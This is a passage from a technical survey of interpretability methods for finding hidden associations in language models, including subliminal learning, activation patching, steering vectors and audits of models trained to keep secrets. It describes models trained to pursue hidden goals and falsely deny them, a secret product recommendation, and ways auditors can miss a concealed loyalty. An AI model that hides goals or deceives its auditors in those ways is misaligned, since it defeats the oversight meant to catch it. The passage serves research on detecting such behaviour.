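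*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version, the sender encodes each new batch of labels using a probe trained on the labels already sent. Each label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe assigned to the correct label before being trained on it. With 18 equally common animals, sending a label without a probe takes log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits, so 1,110 labels take about 4,600. The total falls if the probe can learn a real regularity from the earlier labels, and it falls further if the probe needs few examples to do so. A random pairing of hidden states and labels can't lower the total, because the earlier labels don't help predict the later ones.

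A simpler precaution is to train the probe to recognise the favourite animal from prompts without numbers, such as "You love owls" and "You love eagles", and then apply it unchanged to "You love 087". The probe can't have learned the pairing from its labels, because its training data never paired a number with an animal.

A linear probe can still give misleading results. It has to divide its probability among the animals even when none is present, and it may assign owls a high probability for every number. Its scores therefore need the same double centring as the outputs. The probe will also miss the association if the model represents owls differently after 087 than after the word "owls".

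### Information that the model doesn't use

Even if a probe passes all these checks, the owl association it finds may have no influence on the model's answer. Velmurugan cites a 2022 review by Belinkov for this general limit of probes. The results from the bracket-matching models and the truthfulness probe in Gemma don't establish how common the problem is when large models write ordinary text.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied whether a model writing a rhyming couplet has already prepared the second line's rhyme at the line break, before writing any of that line. For example, if the first line ends in "fright", the model might already have prepared "night" to end the second.

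Claude wrote 1,200 couplets, and Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models wrote new second lines from the first lines alone. Linear probes were trained to predict the last word of the new line from hidden states at different positions, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing. That word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than one based only on word frequency.

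The probes did far better than that at the line break. In the largest model of each family, they were also clearly more accurate there than at the first word of the new line. For Gemma, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In the Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, the advantage could have been zero.

Ma and Rui then copied the state at the line break from a couplet with a different rhyme, to see whether the model would switch to that rhyme. Gemma 27B switched in up to 63% of attempts. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never did, although the probes could read the rhyme at the line break. Copying the state at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in those two models. They seem to take the rhyme from "fright" when they need it, without using the information at the line break.

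One possible reason is that attention copies information to places where the model never uses it. A line break that attends to "fright" will contain some trace of that word, and a probe can predict likely rhymes from it. The same could easily happen with numbers. After "You love 087", many later tokens may contain a trace of 087, and a probe could find "owl" in all of them even if the model uses only one, or none.

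The copying experiments used only five pairs of prompts, and the 63% for Gemma has an interval of 48% to 78%. The near-zero results at the line break don't prove that the state there is useless. "Fright" is still in the text, so a model could use both that state and the word, and rely on the word when the two disagree.

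## Testing whether an internal state controls the answer

To find out whether a model uses a hidden state, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the answer changes. The researcher can copy in a state from another run, add or remove a single direction, or edit the output vectors that turn the state into logits.

### Swapping one number's state for another's

In the patching experiment, Velmurugan runs the reverse query with two numbers and mixes the runs:

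1. Choose the numbers before seeing any results. Velmurugan drew 256 three-digit numbers at random from those that Llama stores as single tokens, and grouped them into 128 pairs.
2. Run the prompt with one number of a pair, the donor. Save the hidden state at the last position, where the model is about to name an animal.
3. Run the prompt with the other number, the recipient, as far as the same layer, and replace its state at the last position with the saved one.
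4. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the logit of each of the 18 animals.
5. Exchange the roles of the two numbers and repeat. Do all this at five depths, roughly 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 97% of the way through the model.

The recipient's prompt still contains its own number, and every other position keeps its original state. The later layers therefore have access to conflicting information from the copied state, which comes from the donor's number, and from the recipient's number, which they can still access through attention.

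The score for an animal is its logit minus the mean logit of the other 17. For each animal, Velmurugan then fits a regression over the 256 swaps:

$$z_a(\text{patched}) = \alpha + \beta\, z_a(\text{donor}) + \gamma\, z_a(\text{recipient}) + \text{error}$$

The scores on the right come from the two runs without patching. The answer follows the donor completely if β is 1 and γ is 0, and the swap made no difference if β is 0 and γ is 1. Subtracting the other animals' mean removes any effect a number has on all animals equally, and the constant α absorbs the animal's average score, so the regression has much the same effect as double centring.

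Here is one swap with invented logits and only three animals:

| Run | Owl | Eagle | Cat | Owl score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor, 087 | 14.0 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 2.0 |
| Recipient, 312 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 11.5 | −1.0 |

In both runs the other two animals average 12.0, so the owl scores are 14.0 − 12.0 = 2.0 for the donor and 11.0 − 12.0 = −1.0 for the recipient. Suppose α is zero and we swap the states halfway through the model. With Velmurugan's average coefficients for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the expected owl score after the swap is 0.038 × 2.0 + 0.943 × (−1.0) = −0.87, close to the recipient's original −1.0. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it is 0.773 × 2.0 + 0.189 × (−1.0) = 1.36, most of the way to the donor's 2.0.

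The full set of average coefficients shows when control passes from one number to the other:

| Depth of the swap | 8B donor | 8B recipient | 70B donor | 70B recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.007 | 0.989 |
| 50% | 0.038 | 0.943 | 0.773 | 0.189 |
| 75% | 0.592 | 0.435 | 0.938 | 0.072 |
| about 90% | 0.780 | 0.244 | 0.948 | 0.061 |
| about 97% | 0.974 | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.020 |

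Velmurugan summarises each donor column by the area under its curve, joining the points with straight lines and dividing the area by the last depth. The result is 0.254 for the smaller model and 0.540 for the 70-billion-parameter model, which has the higher value for all 18 animals. The interval for the difference is 0.272 to 0.300.

"Earlier" here means earlier in relative depth. Layer 40 is halfway through the larger model, but the smaller model has fewer than 40 layers. At the same relative depth, the larger model also has more layers left to use the copied state. Velmurugan therefore compares the two models when each has eight layers left, and the donor coefficients are still 0.592 and 0.948.

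The logit lens didn't show this difference, because its curves were nearly the same for both models. The larger model uses the state before the lens can read much of the answer from it. This is the reverse of the rhyme case, where some models held rhymes but didn't seem to use them.

### What the swap can and cannot establish

The donor coefficient is the fraction of the donor's owl score that remains after the swap, whatever the size of that score. A coefficient near 1 therefore doesn't mean that 087 favours owls. It could be 1 even if the numbers changed the owl's logit by only a thousandth. After the last layer it must be 1, for any animal and any number, because the model computes its logits from this state alone. The swap locates the number's influence within the model, but measuring the strength of that influence requires the queries.

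The copied state may also contain no representation of "owl". The swap replaces the whole state, including any record of which number the model read. If the state halfway through the larger model encodes only "087", and later layers derive the animal from that, the answer will follow the donor just as closely. This would also explain why the lens detects so little there.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations:

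- **Shuffled donors.** Velmurugan repeated the regression using the score of a number that was not the donor. The coefficients stayed near zero at every depth.
- **Wrong animals.** The regression for owls used the donor's score for another animal instead, and so on through all 17 possible shifts. The areas stayed within about 0.04 of zero in the smaller model and 0.07 in the larger. Exact zeros would be surprising, because the 18 scores in a run add up to zero, so a high score for one animal has to go with lower scores for others.
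- **Identity patches.** Copying a state into the run it came from should change nothing, and it changed nothing. This catches programming errors such as writing to the wrong layer.

The result also holds without subtracting the other animals' mean, since raw logits give areas of 0.267 and 0.541. If any one of the 128 pairs is left out, the difference between the models stays between 0.285 and 0.288.

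Shuffling the donors is the control that Velmurugan's first formula failed, because of the shared recipient score. To see how large the false effect can be, suppose we regress "patched minus recipient" on "donor minus recipient". Near the end of the model, the patched score is almost equal to the true donor's score *d*. If we now shuffle the donors, so that *d*\* is the score of an unrelated number and *r* is the recipient's, the slope is

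$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(d - r,\; d^* - r)}{\mathrm{Var}(d^* - r)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

when the three scores are independent with the same variance σ². A number that had no part in the swap would seem to control half the answer. Velmurugan replaced the formula while testing the method on the smaller model, before collecting the data for the comparison between models, and describes the change as a repair rather than part of the original plan.

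This is a preprint by one author on one pair of models from the same release. The difference between 0.254 and 0.540 is a solid measurement for these two models, but it doesn't establish a general effect of model size. The five depths tested are also widely spaced. In the larger model, control passes to the donor somewhere between layers 20 and 40, and the straight line between those points is a guess about what happens in between.

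### The position can decide the result

Nief and colleagues patched a preference that a student model had learned in training, not from a prompt. The donor was a Qwen student with its learned LoRA correction switched on and Qwen's default system message. The recipient was the same model with the correction switched off and the ChatGPT system message. They copied only the outputs of the feedforward layers (which process each position separately) in the first half of the model.

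Copying these outputs at many different positions was enough to recreate the preference. They didn't have to be copied at the word "Qwen", where the student's own preference seems to originate. Copying them at the last position before the answer did not work, so Nief and colleagues infer that attention has to process the signal before it can affect the answer.

The Llama results are at least compatible with this. In the smaller model, copying the whole state at the last position gave a donor coefficient of 0.001 a quarter of the way through the layers and 0.592 three quarters of the way through. Presumably attention carries the number's influence to the last position between those layers. The experiments differ in too many ways for a closer comparison, but in both, a researcher who patched only the last position in the early layers would have found no control over the answer and might have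 reported that there was no link.

Nief and colleagues also copied outputs from half of the network's layers together, so their result applies to the group as a whole. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared patching several neighbouring layers at once with patching each alone and summing the effects. The joint patch typically gave a peak effect at least 20% higher. Several layers may together produce an effect that no single layer can, and a joint patch also stops the original information from re-entering between them. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

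### Adding a direction and taking it away

A state is sufficient if putting it into a run without the cue produces the answer, and necessary if taking it out of a run with the cue removes the answer. Neither result implies the other. If two routes each lead from 087 to "owl", each is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other still produces the answer. If the model needs both routes at once, each is necessary but not enough on its own.

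Velmurugan's swap tests sufficiency, and the test is fairly demanding because the recipient's own number is still in the prompt. It doesn't show that the model needs the state at that position. Blank and colleagues tested both sufficiency and necessity for a single direction in each of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

They begin with two average differences between hidden states. The teacher vector is the change that an instruction such as "You love cats" makes in the original model. The student vector is the change that training on the teacher's numbers makes, with the same neutral system message before and after:

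$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{original}}(\text{trait}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral}, x)\right]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral}, x)\right]$$

Here *x* ranges over the number prompts. As training went on, the student's average change pointed more and more toward the teacher vector. A student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher stayed at a cosine of about 0.1 with that vector.

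To test sufficiency, Blank and colleagues added the student vector to the original model's hidden states. The model then expressed the trait much more often, without any training. To test necessity, they took the trained student and reset its component along this direction to the value it has in the original model:

$$h' = h_{\text{student}} + \left(\hat{v}\cdot h_{\text{original}} - \hat{v}\cdot h_{\text{student}}\right)\hat{v}$$

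The hat means that the vector has length 1. For example, if the direction is (1, 0), the student's state is (5, 2) and the original model's state is (1, 3), the new state is (1, 2), so only the first entry of the student's state changes. Setting that entry to zero would be simpler, but the model might never have a zero there.

This replacement removed more than half of the trait behaviour, so the direction is important. But some of the preference remained without it, and adding the vector to Qwen did not produce the full preference for cats. Blank and colleagues say they don't claim a complete explanation.

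Intervening on the teacher gave clearer results. Students acquired almost none of the trait when they were trained on numbers the teacher wrote with the teacher vector removed but the instruction to love the animal still in place. They did acquire the trait when the teacher wrote the numbers with the vector added and no instruction.

For Qwen, Blank and colleagues added a teacher vector taken from layer 23, at three times its natural size, but removed one taken from layer 20. For Gemma, they used layer 28 to add and layer 10 to remove. The findings that the vector is "sufficient" and "necessary" are therefore about different vectors, extracted in the same way from different layers. Choosing the layer and strength that work best also gives steering more chances to succeed, so the same search should be run on a random or unrelated vector.

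These tests suggest how owl and 087 could be linked, but don't show that they are. A single direction apparently changes both which animal the model prefers and which numbers it writes, so two outputs can vary together even if their output vectors don't overlap. To test this link, a researcher could add the owl teacher's vector and check whether 087 becomes more likely by a larger amount than other numbers do, then remove the vector when the prompt says "You love owls" and check whether that extra increase disappears.

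### Editing the output vectors

Output-vector overlap is the part of the token entanglement hypothesis that a researcher can edit directly. Madl edited this overlap in experiments where a student model learns from a teacher that favours one word, such as "seven", while the training loss excludes that word. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the student's probability for the excluded word rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5, which Madl calls leakage.

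Madl first changed the training signal without changing the vectors, by dropping the favoured word's nearest neighbours from the loss along with the word itself. Leakage fell from 0.49 to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03 when the closest 5, 20 and 100 neighbours were dropped. It stayed at 0.49 when the same numbers of random tokens, matched for frequency, were dropped instead. These figures come from a single run, but the pattern is hard to explain by the amount of missing data, which leaves the neighbours as what carries the preference.

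They could carry it because their output vectors overlap with that of "seven" or because they are related in meaning, and for "eight" and "nine" both are true. To separate these, Madl edited the output vector of "seven" itself, subtracting the part that lies in the space spanned by its neighbours' vectors:

$$w' = w - P_N\, w$$

*P*<sub>N</sub> is the projection onto that space. If the output vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the only neighbour is (1, 0), the edited vector is (0, 0.6), and its dot product with the neighbour is zero. Pushing the hidden state towards the neighbour then no longer raises the logit of "seven".

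Leakage fell from about 0.5 to below 0.001 for teachers trained from five random seeds. After the edit, a student trained directly on the favoured word still gave it a probability of 0.93, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. Editing the vector against a random space of the same dimension had no effect. In a Pythia model about seventeen times larger, tested on one word, leakage fell from 0.54 to almost zero.

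The random space is a limited control because the edit changes the vector's length as well as its direction. In the example, the edit shortens the vector from 1 to 0.6, which tends to lower the word's softmax probability. Removing a random space shortens the vector much less, because the space wasn't chosen to align with it. Shortening the vector by the same amount without turning it would separate the effect of length from the effect of direction. Madl acknowledges this problem and relies on another experiment to settle it.

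In that experiment there was no biased teacher, and the output vector of "seven" was unchanged. The student trained to match the original model's probabilities, with extra probability on the neighbours. The probability of the favoured word rose to 0.07 with an extra 0.2 and to 0.13 with an extra 0.4. Adding the same amounts to random tokens instead left it at 0.0002 or less. So raising the neighbours' probability is enough to create some of the leakage, though far less than the full 0.5. Leakage also remained intact when only the layers below the output matrix could learn, so the overlap Madl removed was there before the student's training began.

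These results are good evidence that overlapping output vectors carry the preference in Madl's setup. They don't settle whether overlap explains the link between "owl" and "087", because the neighbours of "seven" are mostly other numbers. Madl also ran a version closer to the original subliminal learning experiment, training students on number sequences to pass on a favourite digit. The digit's probability rose from 0.00015 to about 0.017, and the output-vector edit removed the rise. But this test, too, used numbers to pass on a preference for a number. The effect is small, and Madl doesn't claim that overlap is the main carrier of preferences in such data.

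A closer test would subtract the component along 087's output vector from the output vector of "owl" and rerun the reverse query, without any training. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.05, so the edit would shorten the owl vector by only about 0.1%, too little to matter much. If "You love 087" still raised the probability of "owl" as much as before, direct overlap between the two vectors would not be the cause. This test requires a model with separate input and output matrices, because otherwise the edit would also change the input vector for "owl".

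An output-vector edit can also miss an association completely. Madl trained teachers to agree with a user's factual claims whether or not they were true. Students still acquired 63% of the effect when the loss excluded the words of agreement and correction. Excluding the neighbours of those words as well reduced this only to 59%, although the same step had almost eliminated leakage for single words. Madl then built hybrids of a student and its original model. The student's layers with the original output matrix kept the behaviour in full, while the original layers with the student's output matrix showed almost none of it. An auditor who only edited output vectors could therefore miss a concealed loyalty, which is more like this habit than like a favourite word.

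### States that no prompt would produce

Every intervention makes the model compute something it would not have computed otherwise. In Velmurugan's experiment, the donor state and the recipient's other states all come from real runs, but no prompt produces the combination. The last position has processed 087, while the system message contains 312. If the later layers respond strangely to this mismatch, the change in the answer may be weak evidence of what they normally do.

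*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention often move a model's states outside their natural range. It cites experiments that multiply a feature's strength by as much as 15. Steering with three times the natural vector is modest by comparison. Such divergence isn't always harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds a test of methods for detecting the harmful cases. It also cites a finding that a patching estimate mixes the effect of the patched state with its interactions with the rest of the run, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the old and new states. That distance should be fairly small when the prompts differ only in a single three-digit number.

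Zhang and Nanda show the effect of a less natural comparison, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". In GPT-2 small, a few attention heads copy the name they attend to, and they normally give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the same heads switch to "John". Adding random noise to that word's input vector instead makes the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

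They then restored the states of the earlier heads that normally direct this attention. This recovered the whole preference for "Mary" after the change of name (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after the noise (0.49). The noise had damaged more than the information under study, so the same heads looked half as important. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend exchanging one natural prompt for another, as Velmurugan does.

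### Directions that work only when patched

Patching a single direction can produce the expected answer through a part of the model that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give a simple example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A network takes a number *x*, computes the hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output always equals the input. Only the third entry contributes to the output, because the first isn't used and the second is always zero.

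Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, so their hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve the third entry, replaces the recipient's component, 1/√2, with the donor's, 5/√2. This adds 4/√2 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0), to the recipient's state. The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the donor's answer.

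The patch changed the output by moving the difference between the runs from the first entry into the second. The second entry affects the output but is zero in every natural run. Copying both entries in full gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the effect vanishes. The patch therefore does not show that the network stores its input in the first two entries and uses them.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task with the two names. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. Patching one direction in a feedforward layer, found by searching for the direction with the largest effect, removed 46.7%. Patching the entire layer, which includes that direction, increased the preference by 8%. They then split the direction into a part that can affect the rest of the model and a part that can't. Patching the first part alone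 removed 13.5%, and patching the second alone removed 0%. Most of the effect appeared only when both parts were patched together.

A direction in the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) passed the same check. It removed 140.7% of the preference, enough to reverse it on average, and still removed 127.5% without its invisible part. Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion in many feedforward layers, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* notes that Wu and colleagues have disputed how often it occurs in practice.

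Velmurugan copies the entire state, so this illusion can't arise there. Blank and colleagues patch the student along one direction, using the same mathematical form as the toy example. They work in the residual stream, where the risk seems lower, and both adding and removing the direction had the expected effect. Comparing the one-direction patch with a swap of the whole state at the same layer would still be an easy precaution.

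### Choosing what to measure

How important a patch looks can also depend on how the researcher scores its effect. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Zhang and Nanda patched feedforward layers at each token of the subject's name. The total effect at the last token was 4.33 times the total at the middle tokens when they measured the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times when they measured the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. The second measure therefore gives much weaker evidence that the model recalls the fact at the last token.

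Probability is particularly bad at detecting parts of a model that work against an answer, because it can't fall below zero. In the task with the names, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 on the corrupted prompt, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted an attention head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a negative effect meant a drop of at least 0.027. A head known to work against the correct answer lowered the probability by 0.022, so this measure missed it, but the logit difference detected it.

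The same would happen with a number that makes owls less likely. If "owl" has a base rate of 1%, patching in that number's state can lower its probability by at most one percentage point, while a number that makes owls more likely can raise it by up to 99. A difference of logits has no such lower limit, and it cancels any effect that raises all animals' logits equally. Velmurugan's score has both properties.

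### When the rest of the model compensates

Removal tests also have a problem, because other parts of the model may make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer in a language model can cause another to compensate, even if no parts were disabled during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual attention heads in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete.

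Some of those heads were in the last layer, with no later attention or feedforward layer to repair the loss. The final normalisation step can cause this repair by itself. Suppose the final state is (3, 4), where the 4 comes from the head under test. Scaled to length 1, it becomes (0.6, 0.8), and a token with output vector (1, 1) gets a logit of 1.4. Without the head, the state is (3, 0), which scales to (1, 0) and gives a logit of 1.0. The head contributed 0.8 to the original logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.4.

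A small drop after a removal is therefore weak evidence that the removed part was unimportant. When removing one direction eliminates more than half of a student's trait behaviour, the rest may come from a second route that was already active or from one that became active only after the removal. Blank and colleagues made the replacement at every layer in Qwen, which stops later layers from rebuilding the same direction but not from using another. They made it at only one layer in Gemma, so later layers could do either.

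## Which method finds more when the answer is known

To compare output and internal methods fairly, researchers need models whose hidden fact they already know, usually because they planted it. In these comparisons, output methods have done best when a model can generate a description of that fact, and internal methods on models with very narrow fine-tuning. That narrowness may make internal methods look more effective than they are.

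### Secrets that a model denies knowing

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to act on a fact and deny knowing it:

- A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model plays a guessing game called Taboo. It gives hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but refuses to say it. The word never appears in its training data, so the model has to infer it from example hints.
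- Another Gemma 2 model answers as if the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man) and claims not to know the user's gender.
- A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model follows an extra instruction, such as to reply in Polish. The prompt contains this instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and the model refuses to reveal what it means.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and shown one prompt, the tested model's reply and the result of one method. It got one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 rated how close in meaning each of the five guesses was to the actual instruction, and the best rating counted.

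The two most successful output methods are prefilling and having the model write as the user. In prefilling, the auditor starts the reply with words such as "My secret is:" and the model continues it. In the other method, the model writes the user's next message, which begins with a correct guess at the secret. Training taught the model to keep the secret when it writes as the assistant, but may not have taught it to do so when it writes as the user.

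The internal methods use hidden states from a middle layer. One is the logit lens. Another lists the tokens whose embeddings (the vectors for individual tokens) are most similar to the hidden states. A third uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into features, and gives the auditor either descriptions of the most informative features or the tokens closest to those features.

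When the prompt asked for the secret directly, the auditor scored as follows, out of 100:

| What the auditor saw besides the prompt and reply | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens most similar to the hidden states | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Autoencoder descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Autoencoder tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
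| A reply with random noise in the hidden states | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| A prefilled reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| A message the model wrote as the user | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The two output methods nearly solved both the instruction and gender tasks. The internal methods also helped, but the best one for gender was among the weaker ones for the instruction, so an auditor who doesn't know the answer wouldn't know which internal method to trust.

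No method worked well on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without representing the word internally, so internal methods often have nothing to detect. Training had also strongly suppressed the English word, which blocks prefilling. Asking for the word in another language made prefilling notably more successful.

The internal methods did much better on the secret word when the prompt asked for a hint, because the model then has to use the word. The auditor guessed the word 42.1% of the time from the hint alone, and 84.0% of the time when it also had logit lens readouts. When those readouts came from the original Gemma model, which has no secret, its accuracy fell to 19.4%. The gain therefore came from the fine-tuned model's secret, and irrelevant readouts can make a weak auditor less accurate than having none.

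But this doesn't show that internal methods beat output methods at finding the word. Cywiński and colleagues didn't try prefilling on these prompts. The auditor was also a 4-billion-parameter model, and a better auditor might guess the word from the hints alone.

The comparison has two other limits. Cywiński and colleagues count prefilling as an output method, but ordinary chat users can't start the model's reply or have the model write the user's next message. An auditor with only a chat window would lose the two best methods in the table. The researchers also tuned the methods, including the wording of the prefilled text, on separate validation prompts, but a real auditor would have no known secret to tune on.

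Prefilling works here because the models can state their secrets, but a model may not be able to state an association between owl and 087. The forward and reverse queries also use a kind of prefilling, since they begin the reply with "My favorite animal is the", but they measure the probability of a particular token instead of checking whether the model reveals a secret.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

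Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave their auditor no such hint. Their method needs the weights of both the fine-tuned model and the model it came from:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and save the hidden states in the middle layer at each of the first five token positions.
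2. At each position *j*, subtract the original model's state from the fine-tuned model's state and average over the samples:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right]$$

3. Turn the average difference into tokens. The logit lens is one way. Another, called Patchscope, inserts the difference into a prompt that has the model repeat tokens, and records which token the model produces.
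4. Add the difference to the fine-tuned model's hidden states as a steering vector while it answers 20 everyday requests.
5. Give the tokens and the steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which has to describe what the model learned in fine-tuning. The agent may also send a few prompts to both models.

The web text is unrelated to the fine-tuning, so any sign of the training topic in the average difference must come from a constant shift that is present whatever the input.

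These shifts were easy to interpret. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers added its difference vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cake baking. For a Qwen2.5 7B student that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, the ten most likely Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The agent identified this preference without prompting the model.

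That result is interesting for subliminal learning because nobody had to guess the cue. But it comes from only one student, and the difference vector doesn't show which numbers carried the preference or whether the model links any particular number to cats.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice on subjects such as medicine and investing, six played Taboo, and one was the cat student. The comparison agents got ordinary answers to the same 20 requests instead of the readouts. A grader given the correct answers scored each description from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the agent had found the broad topic.

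| Agent | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Readouts, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Readouts, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No readouts, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues therefore describe the agent with readouts as more than twice as good at finding the broad objective and over 30 times better at finding specific details. The first ratio is solid, but the second depends on a success rate of only 1%. That rate presumably counts each agent's 165 repeated runs, since 1% of 33 models is less than one model, so it reflects just one or two successes. The gain from 1% to 30% is still large.

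The agents without readouts also used fairly simple prompting, and might have done better with prefilled replies or log probabilities. They still did very well on the Taboo models, because the game comes up openly in those models' replies.

The method doesn't need the exact model from before the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues also compared some of the false-fact models with the corresponding base model, from before chat training, so the difference included everything chat training had changed. The agent's grades did not change significantly.

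### Traces that come from narrow training

Minder and colleagues interpret the strength of these traces mainly as a warning about the test models. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always making text about cakes slightly more likely, which is a form of overfitting.

They tested this explanation in three small models by resetting the component along the difference vector to its value in the original model. Blank and colleagues use the same kind of replacement. After the reset, all three models predicted the fine-tuning documents worse, and two predicted ordinary web text better. The third, a Gemma model, predicted ordinary text slightly worse, but resetting unrelated directions had about the same effect.

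Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removes the traces. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Even 4,000 added samples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of the two, no agent averaged above grade 2. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, however, mixing also made the model learn the false facts less firmly, which may partly explain the weaker traces. This trade-off was much smaller in the other two models.

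Broad chat training left few traces or none, so the 91% figure may have little bearing on unwanted associations that a model acquires during ordinary, varied training. It could be more relevant to tampering in which someone fine-tunes a model on a narrow dataset without mixing in other data.

Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft, where they trained the Taboo and gender models without unrelated conversations and the internal methods were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They then added ten unrelated conversations for every conversation that carried the secret, and the scores in the first table come from models trained on this mix. The way researchers plant associations can therefore favour internal methods when the methods are compared.

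### Cases where internal access adds little

The results differ for hidden goals. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. One makes up citations when asked about AI safety. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, then tried to tell the false denials from the honest ones.

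Their internal method was a probe that reads several layers and many token positions together. They trained it on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled for whether the model says something it has reason to believe is false. In most of these transcripts, the text alone is enough to show that the statement is false, unlike when a model denies having a hidden goal.

The output method needed no training. After each denial, they asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the log probabilities of the two possible replies:

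$$\text{score} = \log p(\text{No}) - \log p(\text{Yes})$$

A model that has just lied may still answer "Yes", but the score will be higher if the model assigns "No" a higher probability than it does after an honest denial.

The two methods performed about equally well. The median AUROC over the eight models was 91.3% for the log probabilities and 90.8% for the probe, where guessing gives 50%. Using probabilities can help an output method a lot, because a lying model and an honest one can write identical denials.

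These figures probably describe fairly clear cases, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor of the model's written reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged. Both methods also need someone to ask about the right goal.

Like ordinary queries, the probe can miss a hidden goal when the context doesn't trigger it. One model secretly recommended a fictional cloud provider, but only when its system message identified the user as an enterprise customer. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers, at a 2% false-positive rate. When the system message described a free-tier user, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting.

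They describe the wider record as mixed. In several earlier studies, probes matched or beat monitors that read only text. But Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective on seven of the same eight hidden-goal models, and Hollinsworth and colleagues got good results on most of them with a different probe. A negative result for one probe is therefore weak evidence against internal methods in general.

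The main contrary result comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who built the 56 models with planted behaviours. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that Sheshadri's team found no improvement when an auditing agent had internal tools. This result and the large gain that Minder and colleagues report can both be right, because internal tools add less if the agent already has good ways of questioning the model, or if training left only faint traces. An agent can also misread a tool, as the Taboo auditor did when irrelevant readouts cut its accuracy by more than half.

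### What ordinary associations reveal about hidden states

These tests all use facts that researchers planted. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) instead used associations that models already have between common nouns to test how well a model's answers recover the similarity of its hidden states.

The researchers tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 nouns, using two tasks. In the forced-choice task, the model saw a noun with 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun had 313 trials, which together paired it with every other noun once. In the free-association task, the model saw a noun and named five words that came to mind, with 126 trials per noun. Both tasks used only the text of the model's answers and gave just over 600 responses per noun.

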